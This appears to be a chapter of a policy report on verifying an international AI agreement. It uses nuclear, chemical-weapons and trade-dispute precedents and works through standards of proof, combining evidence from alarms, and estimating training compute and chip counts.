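### North Korea in 1993

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Samples that inspectors took at its nuclear complex suggested that it had done so several times over several years. The waste from that work would have helped to show how much plutonium there really was, and American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had disguised one place where it stored such waste. Hans Blix then requested access to two sites, which North Korea refused, saying they were military.

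The IAEA therefore had good evidence that the declaration was wrong, but it could not tell how much plutonium North Korea had left out. On 1 April 1993 its Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council. The following year North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure the rods they needed, which destroyed the best remaining record of the reactor's past operation. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The case remains open, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) addressed it again at the Board's September meeting.

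Sampling worked well in this case because the inspectors had been inside the complex before the dispute began, but their powers were weakest when they found something.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran had been reducing the IAEA's access for years before the agency lost nearly all of it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had made and will never be able to restore that record.

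On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them in November.

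By late February 2026, Iran had let the agency's inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, sets out very precisely what the agency knows and does not know.

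| Question | What the IAEA could say |
|---|---|
| How much enriched uranium did Iran have on 13 June 2025? | An estimated 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg |
| How much does it have now, and where? | No information |
| Has it stopped enriching uranium? | Cannot verify |
| How many centrifuges does it have? | No information; no access to the workshops since February 2021 |
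| Did the 2026 attacks damage its sites? | Satellite images show damage at several |
| Where exactly is the new Isfahan plant? | Not known |

Satellite pictures have been useful mainly for deciding where to ask for access. In February they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, so the agency asked to go in. They also showed activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites, but the agency could not tell its purpose.

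The position has barely changed since. In its November report, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency has no evidence that Iran has moved the uranium into a weapons programme, but it has no basis for ruling that out. The Board could still act on Iran's failure to meet its reporting and access duties, which was easier to prove. In September it referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance.

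Iran says it cannot safely admit inspectors. In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the money might tempt inspectors to spy, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote to promise that the agency would try to protect confidential information (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Four Western governments told the Board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

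The IAEA holds that nothing in the agreement lets Iran suspend it, and legally this is the better argument. But Iran's fear is plausible, because inspectors have to confirm where the uranium is, and an attacker would need the same information to bomb it. Iran would hide the uranium if it were building a bomb or if it only expected another air raid, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in peacetime.

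### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of inspecting sites while protecting secrets explains most of the absence of arms control. A state could remove the fear that it is cheating by admitting inspectors, so that fear cannot be the whole explanation. States often refuse because the inspectors would learn other things too.

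Their model has two states. State B may secretly try to arm, and state A watches and may respond with an arms build-up or war. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the value the agreement saves the two sides, *G* is how much more B gets by arming than if the agreement collapses, and *δ*, slightly less than 1, discounts the future. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because B succeeds and can no longer hide it.

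Suppose B's attempts to cheat succeed 10% of the time, and A's satellites and spies catch 20% of the failed attempts. If A also learns of every successful attempt, it detects cheating with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 28%. If inspectors raise the detection rate for failed attempts to 80%, the overall probability rises to 82%, and a much smaller reward is enough to keep B honest. But inspectors may also show A where B is weak. If A would then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, B cannot safely let inspectors in. For some weapons, any access that is enough to reassure A would reveal too much for B to be safe.

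Coe and Vaynman's best example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. Limits on large warships worked better because navies could verify them without inspectors, by spying on each other.

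The three periods Coe and Vaynman study, which include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so their theory has a broad scope. But it does not show that secrecy was always the main obstacle. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because adequate inspections reveal so much, which is plausible but difficult to test. In her 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

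The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI data centres are as conspicuous as silos from outside, but the work inside, like a fermenter's, can be civilian or military and may involve trade secrets.

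### Separating evidence of compliance from other secrets

In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Daley considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare training runs above a compute threshold, which is close to the second duty in the illustrative agreement. Daley argues that the monitoring system should be built to produce evidence of compliance separately from other information, because a promise by inspectors to ignore other secrets is not enough. In Daley's view, the inspected side should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Vaynman made the related point in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that the effect of a new technology depends partly on whether a state can demonstrate control over the information it gathers.

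Daley also points out that better analysis makes seemingly harmless data more revealing. A series of signed reports about total chip use might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine even a narrow report with satellite pictures, hiring data and research papers to help guess when the next model will be ready. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better software.

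Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose database covers 33 arms control treaties, are more hopeful about technology. They would rely first on remote monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors mainly when something looked wrong. This view has some historical support, since most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help, as did the warship limits. Technical checks limited to the question in dispute could expose even fewer secrets.

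Remote sensing can probably find large buildings, but it is less useful for showing what happens inside them. In Iran, overhead cameras could see lorries at a tunnel but not what was in them. A satellite would be even less able to distinguish a training run from heavy chatbot use. Daley accepts that remote sensing reduces intrusion but calls this only half of the account. He also concedes that nobody has shown the proposed separation would work against a hostile government.

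Sending data off the site less often reveals less to a rival but can delay the detection of a violation. Hourly figures for chip use give a rival 8,760 readings a year to analyse, compared with twelve answers from a monthly yes or no on whether an undeclared run has crossed the threshold. But 100,000 chips could finish the run described earlier in 29 days, so a monthly answer might come after the model was complete. One compromise would be to keep the hourly readings sealed at the site, release the monthly answer, and open the readings only after a complaint.

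No inspection design removes all doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither side based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

### Inside an AI data centre

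An inspector in an AI data centre would see racks of servers, network cables, cooling pipes and, in a control room, screens listing the jobs in progress. That might be enough to check compliance with the first duty in the illustrative agreement, which is to declare large data centres. Someone who knows the equipment can tell a hall of AI chips from ordinary cloud servers fairly quickly, even from the doorway, and can check a sample of serial numbers.

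The second duty is harder, because the evidence of what the chips are computing is in the same machines as the owner's secrets.

| What the inspectors might see | Why the owner wants to hide it | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of racks and cables | Competitors could copy how the chips work together | Cover most of it and uncover racks the inspectors choose |
| List of jobs | Reveals the size and timing of experiments | Run an agreed calculation on the list and show only the result |
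| Parameters and training code | Anyone who copies the parameters has the model | No direct access |
| Customers' work | The operator has promised confidentiality | Hide names and content, but count the computing work |
| Power supply and cooling controls | Shows an attacker how to disable the site | Let inspectors read a sealed meter but not study the system |

Some methods from chemical weapons inspections, such as random selection, carry over easily to AI. At 32 chips to a rack, 30,000 chips fill about 940 racks. If 5% of the racks hold something other than what the operator declared, inspectors who pick 60 at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one rack differs, the chance is about 6%, but one rack is too small for a training run of the size at issue.

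Logging off the computers protects commercial data in a chemical plant and still leaves the pipes and tanks to inspect, but it would work very badly in a data centre because it would hide the main evidence. The rule on samples is a better model, because the laboratory reports only whether listed chemicals are present. Similarly, a data centre could run software that both governments had examined on a machine that stays in the building. The software would add up the operations in the job records and report only whether the total exceeded the threshold. The inspectors would still need a way to check that the records were complete and genuine.

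Inspectors of AI chips have no equivalent of the wipe sample. Uranium particles can survive a thorough cleaning, but a finished training run leaves only records, which someone can delete. Continuity of knowledge therefore matters even more than it does for nuclear material. If an operator disconnects the monitoring equipment for three months, inspectors may never find out what the chips did in that time, much as the IAEA can't reconstruct Iran's centrifuge production. The agreement should treat an unexplained gap in monitoring as a breach in itself, just like destroyed logs.

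Krawec suggests that operators could give a central body a confidential inventory of their chips, servers and networking equipment, but thinks this would be hard to achieve soon because no such body exists. With an inventory, inspectors could seal racks or watch the gates, as at Votkinsk. This would work for thousands of chips, which arrive and leave by lorry, but not for a model, which can be sent over a network or carried out on a small storage device. The rule against searching people should also change, at least for inspectors, who should bring in no storage devices of their own and accept a search when they leave.

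The accuser's observer should probably stay outside the building. The inspected state would also accept neutral inspectors more easily than its rival's staff, but treaties between two powers rarely use them. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Iran has suspected even the IAEA, a neutral body, of spying.

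Under the chemical weapons rules, a host that says a locked hall is used for classified military work could keep inspectors out, but would have to find another way to address the accusation. Showing that the hall has room and power for only a few hundred chips may be enough. If it has room for 30,000, a look through the doorway proves nothing, and the host may have no answer it is willing to give. Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by requiring states to keep classified work out of the large data centres they declare, or to put it in separate halls too small for a major training run. Governments would resist because sharing chips between classified and other work is cheaper, but the rule would cost less if they agreed on it before building the halls.

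## Weighing technical evidence and stating a finding

Inspectors rarely get all the evidence they want. They may have counted the chips in one hall, seen another only from the doorway, and found a three-week gap in the meter readings. The fact-finding body then has to decide whether this evidence is enough to say that a state broke the agreement, and how firmly to say it.

### Burden and standard of proof

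International tribunals usually start from the rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. A state that accuses another of a secret training run must prove that the run took place. If the accused state replies that an exception in the agreement allowed the run, it must prove the facts on which the exception depends.

WTO panels add a further step, the prima facie case, which Canada tried to rely on in the aircraft dispute. Under a 1997 Appellate Body decision, quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) on a British fishing ban, such a case creates a presumption that the other side has to rebut. The rule stops an accused government from simply staying silent when the case against it is strong, but it doesn't settle how sure the panel has to be when it reaches its finding.

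The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be before a body can state a finding. Lawyers commonly use four standards, usually ranked from weakest to strongest as reasonable grounds to believe, the balance of probabilities, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed number, which is more than 50%. Judges tend to avoid numbers for the rest, and trade panels rarely name their standard.

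Tribunals generally require more proof for graver charges. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice required evidence that was "fully conclusive". This is reasonable, since a false finding of genocide does far more damage than a false finding about a tariff. But a very high standard also helps whichever state is better at hiding evidence. Under an AI agreement, a mistaken finding of a secret training run might lead the accuser to abandon its own limits, while a body that insisted on near-certainty might never find a breach.

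Fact-finding bodies could at least define the words they use to express confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Few fact-finding bodies define their terms this way. The IAEA has said that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. That statement is accurate, but a government hostile to Iran can quote it as an accusation, and a friendly one can dismiss it.

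### What the OPCW could say about Syria

The OPCW has used the words "reasonable grounds" for two different kinds of finding in Syria. Its Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, and its later Investigation and Identification Team had to establish who had used them.

On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, a suburb of Damascus. The OPCW's mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission examined the two gas cylinders found at the scene and could discuss how they had got there, but the OPCW had no remit at the time of the inspection to identify the perpetrators (Al-Monitor, 2023).

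From 2015, a joint UN and OPCW team assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria, and it graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. In June 2018, over Syrian and Russian opposition, the OPCW's member states gave the OPCW itself the job of assigning blame.

In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. The team's next report shows that a body can make specific findings under a modest standard of proof. According to the OPCW (2021), there were reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit, had dropped at least one cylinder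 on eastern Saraqib at about 21:22 on 4 February 2018. The chlorine affected 12 people, all of whom the team could name.

The team investigated the Douma attack from January 2021 to December 2022. It had 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, models of how the gas had spread and simulations of the cylinders' fall. The investigators set out several possible scenarios and tested each against the evidence (OPCW, 2023). They concluded, again on reasonable grounds, that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.

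The later team had to test the alternatives because Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had already argued for one. His engineering assessment concluded that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. It leaked in May 2019, two months after the mission had issued a report that didn't mention it, and Russia and Syria exploited this. The later team's work answers Henderson well on the substance, but it came almost four years after the leak. The OPCW would have done better to publish the disagreement in 2019 and explain why it preferred the other view, as an Espoo commission has to do with a dissent.

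"Reasonable grounds" is the test that judges at the International Criminal Court apply when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant, and a conviction requires much more. When the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, published the Douma report, he said "the world now knows the facts", which expresses much more certainty than "reasonable grounds" does. He may well have been right about Douma, given how much evidence there was. But a body that adopts a low standard of proof should be careful not to announce its findings as if they had met a high one.

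The low standard is still defensible. Syria refused to cooperate with the identification team, and a criminal standard of proof would have rewarded that refusal. A commission of inquiry also has less need for a criminal standard because it does not sentence anyone to prison.

Mandates may cause more trouble for verifying AI agreements than standards of proof do. A data centre's location does not necessarily show who is responsible for a training run there, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and an American one can rent them in the Gulf. A body authorised only to establish that the run took place could, like the mission in Douma, describe the event well but have no power to say who was responsible.

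### The Mexican corn case

A body can sometimes decide a scientific dispute without settling the science. The clearest recent example is a USMCA case about genetically engineered corn.

In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that immediately banned biotech corn in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other foods and animal feed. Mexico is the largest export market for American corn and bought $5.6 billion worth in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025). The United States requested a panel on 17 August 2023 and made seven claims under the USMCA's chapters on food safety and market access.

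Mexico's defence was partly scientific. Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, much of it as lightly processed tortillas, so the government argued that foreign safety studies did not fit its population. It was also worried about traces of the weedkiller glyphosate, and about engineered genes spreading to the native varieties that Mexican farmers have grown for thousands of years.

Mexico filed four expert reports, and the United States chose not to question the experts. That would be risky in most trials, but the American case did not depend on showing that the experts were wrong. The USMCA lets a country set food safety rules stricter than international standards, as long as it bases them on a risk assessment suited to the circumstances. The United States argued that Mexico had never done such an assessment.

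The panel agreed. To assess a risk, someone has to work out how likely the product is to cause harm in the amounts that people actually eat, and write it down so that others can comment. A government that has only collected studies suggesting possible harm has not done this. The panel upheld all seven claims without having to decide whether genetically engineered corn harms anyone. It issued its final report on 20 December 2024, 491 days after the American request.

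This is a sensible way for three trade lawyers to handle toxicological evidence, because they are good at telling whether a document meets a treaty's requirements but would be poor judges of a rat feeding trial. It is also respectful of governments, because a country that loses on these grounds can do the assessment properly and try again.

The weakness is that the underlying question went unanswered. The two governments had 45 days after the report to agree on a solution. If they failed, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value, as the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn* explains. Mexico withdrew the measures on 5 February 2025, two days after the period ended. Six weeks later it added a ban on growing genetically engineered corn to its constitution. Beveridge & Diamond's *Mexico Bans the Cultivation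 of Genetically Modified Corn* says the amendment does not specifically address imported grain but requires the authorities to evaluate "any other use" of such corn for threats to biosafety. Those evaluations might eventually supply the kind of assessment Mexico lacked in 2024.

Drafters of an AI agreement can therefore require states to carry out a particular procedure and record it before a certain date. Generalists can judge whether a state has done this, even if they have never trained a model. But a state can carry out the procedure badly. If Mexico had produced a long, official but rather poor risk assessment, the panel would have had to decide whether it was good enough.

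### The sandeel case

That was roughly the problem in an arbitration between the European Union and the United Kingdom. Puffins, kittiwakes and many other North Sea animals eat sandeels, small fish that European boats also catch in bulk. From 26 March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing. The EU said the closure broke the two sides' post-Brexit trade agreement, which gave its boats access to British waters until June 2026. The agreement lets either side protect its fish, but requires it to base its measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have regard to whether they are proportionate.

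The case was quick compared with those described earlier. The EU requested the tribunal on 25 October 2024, and three lawyers issued their ruling on 28 April 2025, 185 days later.

Unlike Mexico, Britain had scientific advice on the disputed measure, so the tribunal had to do more than check whether such advice existed. Both sides agreed that the arbitrators did not have to resolve scientific controversies or make their own scientific judgments. But the arbitrators did have to decide whether the advice was objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous, and whether the ban was rationally connected to it. In practice, this required them to examine the science in detail.

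Much of the argument was about a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. The model sorts the sea's life into groups, sets out which group eats which, and works out what happens to each if people catch more or less of one of them. Scientists published it in 2007. An expert group at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fish stocks, approved an update in 2015, and British government scientists then added newer data. They predicted that closing all UK waters would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7% in about ten years.

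To reach that figure, they needed to know how much sandeel fishing the closure would remove. They estimated that 58% of the catch came from UK waters. But they counted only British and EU boats, because no public data showed where Norwegian boats had caught their fish. The EU said the right share was 39%. It made four other criticisms, but the tribunal accepted none of them as a reason to reject the advice.

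| The EU's criticism | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Leaving out Norwegian catches made the 58% too high | The predicted benefits were probably too high, but the EU had not shown that this made a material difference to the advice |
| The model put all sandeels in one group, though many seabirds eat young ones that the boats do not target | The evidence did not exist in a form that Britain could reasonably have used |
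| The results combined diving and surface-feeding seabirds | Hard to understand, but it did not change the total for all seabirds |
| The model spread predators evenly across the North Sea | The EU had not shown that the data to do better were available |
| The model assumed constant fishing until 2100 | The EU had not proved that this was unwarranted |

The dispute over the Norwegian catches shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The tribunal could not tell how the EU had calculated 39%, how Britain had got 41% when it tried to repeat the calculation, or why the British scientists had not used other available data. This left it unsure of the right share, and the uncertainty counted against the EU because the EU had made the claim. The two sides had also argued about whether the WTO's rule on presumptions applied, but the tribunal said it did not need that rule because the ordinary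 burden of proof was enough to decide the case.

The EU had brought no model or expert witness of its own. Britain argued that this alone should defeat the claim, but the tribunal disagreed. It held that a complainant can win by pointing to better advice that was reasonably obtainable, or by showing that the challenged advice is so flawed on its own terms that it cannot be the best available. In the second case, the flaws must be very clear. This rule is fair because otherwise only a government that could afford its own ecosystem model could challenge another government's.

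The tribunal may have been too lenient. The British scientists' own tables included a lower estimate in which 38% of the catch came from UK waters. On that estimate, the gain in seabirds was about 4%, not much more than half the headline figure. The arbitrators noticed this but still held that the advice was the best available, partly because it also included a review of the scientific literature that the EU did not dispute. "It is always possible to highlight flaws in ecosystem models," they wrote. That is true, and a tribunal that rejected every imperfect model would reduce the science available to governments without improving it. But an arbitrator able to redo the calculation might at least have settled whether the share of the catch from UK waters was 39% or 58%.

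Although the science was good enough, the tribunal did not uphold the whole ban. It considered each closure separately, looking at its benefits, its costs and whether an alternative was available. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) sets out the unanimous result. The ban in Scottish waters was lawful, but in English waters Britain had failed to have regard to the principle of proportionality, and so had also broken its promise of full access. Neither ban was discriminatory.

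Each side stressed the parts of the ruling that favored it. The UK government's *Government response* stressed that the tribunal had accepted the science, and it promised a good-faith process to comply. EU Reporter (2025) carried the European Commission's account, which stressed the breach and Britain's duty to comply immediately and report back within 30 days. Because the fault was a failure to consider proportionality properly, the ruling's wording seems to allow Britain to reconsider the closure and keep some form of it.

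The corn and sandeel cases ended so differently largely because the two treaties required the tribunals to answer different questions. If an AI agreement required a state to use the "best available" estimation method, every dispute could become an argument about models, as in the sandeel case. If the agreement named the method and inputs, a panel would mainly check whether the state had used them. Named methods go out of date, perhaps within a year in AI, so the agreement would need a quick way to replace them.

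### Combining two alarms

In the sandeel case, both sides at least worked from the same report. In an arms control dispute, a body is more likely to have several weak pieces of evidence from different sources, and it has to judge how strong they are together.

Suppose a country has 20,000 sites, 2% of which are in breach of an agreement. An alarm, perhaps one based on electricity use, goes off at 90% of the sites in breach and 5% of the compliant ones. That makes 360 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so the probability of a breach at a site where the alarm goes off is about 27%.

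If the alarm goes off at a site, the chance of a breach is 27%, though many people would guess around 90%. The alarm goes off at 360 of the 400 sites in breach and at 980 of the 19,600 compliant sites, so only 360 of the 1,340 alarms are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are so many more compliant sites.

Now suppose that the body has a second alarm, just as good as the first and fully independent of it. It goes off at 324 of the 360 guilty sites and at 49 of the 980 innocent ones. If both alarms have gone off, the chance of a breach is 324 out of 373, or 87%. The same calculation works for any number of alarms:

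odds of a breach afterwards = odds beforehand × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds beforehand are 2 to 98, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.

A 27% probability of a breach gives a body very good reason to look more closely, but it does not justify accusing anyone. A probability of 87% is well above the balance of probabilities, though if the body announced a breach every time it reached that level, about one announcement in eight would be wrong.

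The second alarm adds this much evidence only if its false alarms are independent of the first's, and that assumption is the weak point. Suppose the second alarm uses a satellite to measure heat. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it may well set off both. If half of the innocent sites that set off the first alarm also set off the second, 490 of them remain instead of 49, and the chance of a breach is only 40%, so the second alarm adds little to what the body knew from the first.

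The other weak point is the 2% figure, because no one knows how often states would break an AI agreement, and the result depends heavily on that rate.

| Share of sites in breach | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, with half of the false ones shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% | 6% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 40% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% | 89% |

A government that already distrusts its rival will start near the bottom of this table, and the rival's friends will start near the top, so they can look at the same two alarms and honestly disagree about what happened. A body can't remove that disagreement, but it can report how reliable each alarm is separately from its own estimate of how likely cheating was beforehand. Readers can then substitute their own estimate.

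It should also report the alarms that did not go off. If the first alarm goes off at a site and an independent second one does not, the chance of a breach falls to about 4%. An accuser who submits only the first alarm's reading omits the more important evidence.

In practice, evidence is often less independent than it looks. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials believed that several sources had confirmed reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all of the reporting came from one Iraqi defector, who had made it up. The 66 witness statements from Douma are much stronger evidence than one would be, but people from the same suburb will have talked to each other. The gas models and laboratory samples add more, because those conversations cannot affect them.

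In an AI case, a body would want kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. Electricity and heat readings are nearly the same measurement, so an operator can evade both by spreading a run over several buildings, none of which uses a suspicious amount of power. Either reading is much better paired with an employee's testimony, provided that the employee did not learn about the electricity use from the news. Each extra building may also add to the number of people who know about the run and could testify.

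Inspectors could measure false-alarm rates by testing the alarms at declared sites whose activity they already know. Until they do, figures such as 90% and 5% are guesses, and a body that multiplies guesses together may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Whether a finding binds anyone

A body can weigh the evidence well and still produce a report that nobody has to act on. The weakest reports are purely advisory, like those of a WTO expert review group or the admirals in 1905.

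Special arbitration under Annex VIII of the Law of the Sea Convention goes further, because its findings of fact normally bind both sides. The tribunal can add recommendations only if all the parties want them, and these are not binding. This would fit some AI disputes well. The specialists could establish that a training run used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the two governments could then argue about the consequences without disputing the number again. Both sides would need to trust the specialists a lot, though, because a wrong number would also bind them.

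A USMCA panel report cannot be appealed, and the winner can retaliate if the loser does nothing. The threat of retaliation probably did more to make Mexico back down quickly on corn than the quality of the panel's reasoning did.

A WTO panel report is supposed to be stronger than either. It becomes binding once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which happens automatically unless all the members object or a party to the dispute appeals. But the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments, so a government that loses can keep the report from becoming binding by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing the cases over its origin-marking rules for Hong Kong goods and its steel and aluminium tariffs.

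Some WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. An AI agreement could keep appeals from blocking findings by giving no right of appeal, or by letting a finding take effect while the appeal goes on. The second is safer, since the first leaves no way to correct a mistake like the choice of experts in the hormones case.

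Inspectorates have no binding power of this sort and pass their findings to a political organ. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council discussed the report on Ltamenah, the first in which the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and return to compliance. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights in the OPCW. The penalty was stronger than many people expected from a body that prefers consensus, but it was light for a chemical attack on a town.

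The Security Council, which can impose sanctions, did less. Arias presented the Douma finding to the Council in February 2023, as UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reported. He had already said it was "up to the international community to take action". But Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto, and Rudaw noted that Russia had blocked earlier efforts to have the International Criminal Court investigate. Bashar al-Assad remained president until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

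The findings may still have been worth making, because they gave other governments a basis for their own sanctions and preserved evidence that prosecutors can use now that Assad is out of power. But under an AI agreement between only the United States and China, a finding would have no effect beyond the accuser and the accused unless the agreement set a consequence for it in advance.

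## Establishing how much compute was used

The duty to declare training runs above 10^26 operations depends on a number, which makes it look like the easiest duty in the illustrative agreement to judge. The formula is short:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a body has established that a data centre ran 40,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, like Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Running at full speed for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the chips could have done 2.05 × 10^26 operations. But chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the actual total depends on how long they waited.

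| Utilization | Operations in 60 days | Share of the 10^26 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 × 10^25 | 41% |
| 35% | 7.2 × 10^25 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.03 × 10^26 | 103% |

The run crossed the limit only if utilization was above about 49%. Large training runs usually achieve between 30% and 50%, so this one could have crossed the limit but probably did not. Even a body that knew the exact number of chips, the dates and the power supply could not find a breach on that evidence alone.

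Definitions can also determine whether a total exceeds the limit. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so "peak speed" is ambiguous until the agreement names a number format. Developers also often repeat some calculations during training, because storing the results would take too much memory, and this can add about a third to the work. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations without the repeats comes to about 1.07 × 10^26 with them, so it would exceed a limit of 10^26 only if the repeats counted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, discusses how to count these repeated operations. Drafters could settle both points in a sentence each. If they don't, a panel will have to choose a definition after it knows which side the choice favours.

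### Counting the chips

Chip records are a natural place to start because few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the supply chain depends on TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

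The records have large gaps, though. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Smuggling makes the count less accurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that through 2025 smugglers brought into China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit for adding up chips of different speeds. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China. A secret cluster of 30,000 chips, as in the earlier three-month run, would need less than 5% of the median estimate.

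Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it was at a given time. At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips themselves, and their error should be small if they can choose which racks to open. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if given access.

A chip could also report its own location. Several servers around the world would send it messages and time the replies to work out the farthest it could be from each server. The chip would sign its replies with a private key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of work by its employees Scher and Thiergart warns that the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

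### Satellite images, heat and electricity

Outsiders can estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment without entering it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, and sometimes the fans on each unit, and uses a model to convert the count into an estimate of power capacity. TechSpot reports that the estimate can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on fan speed.

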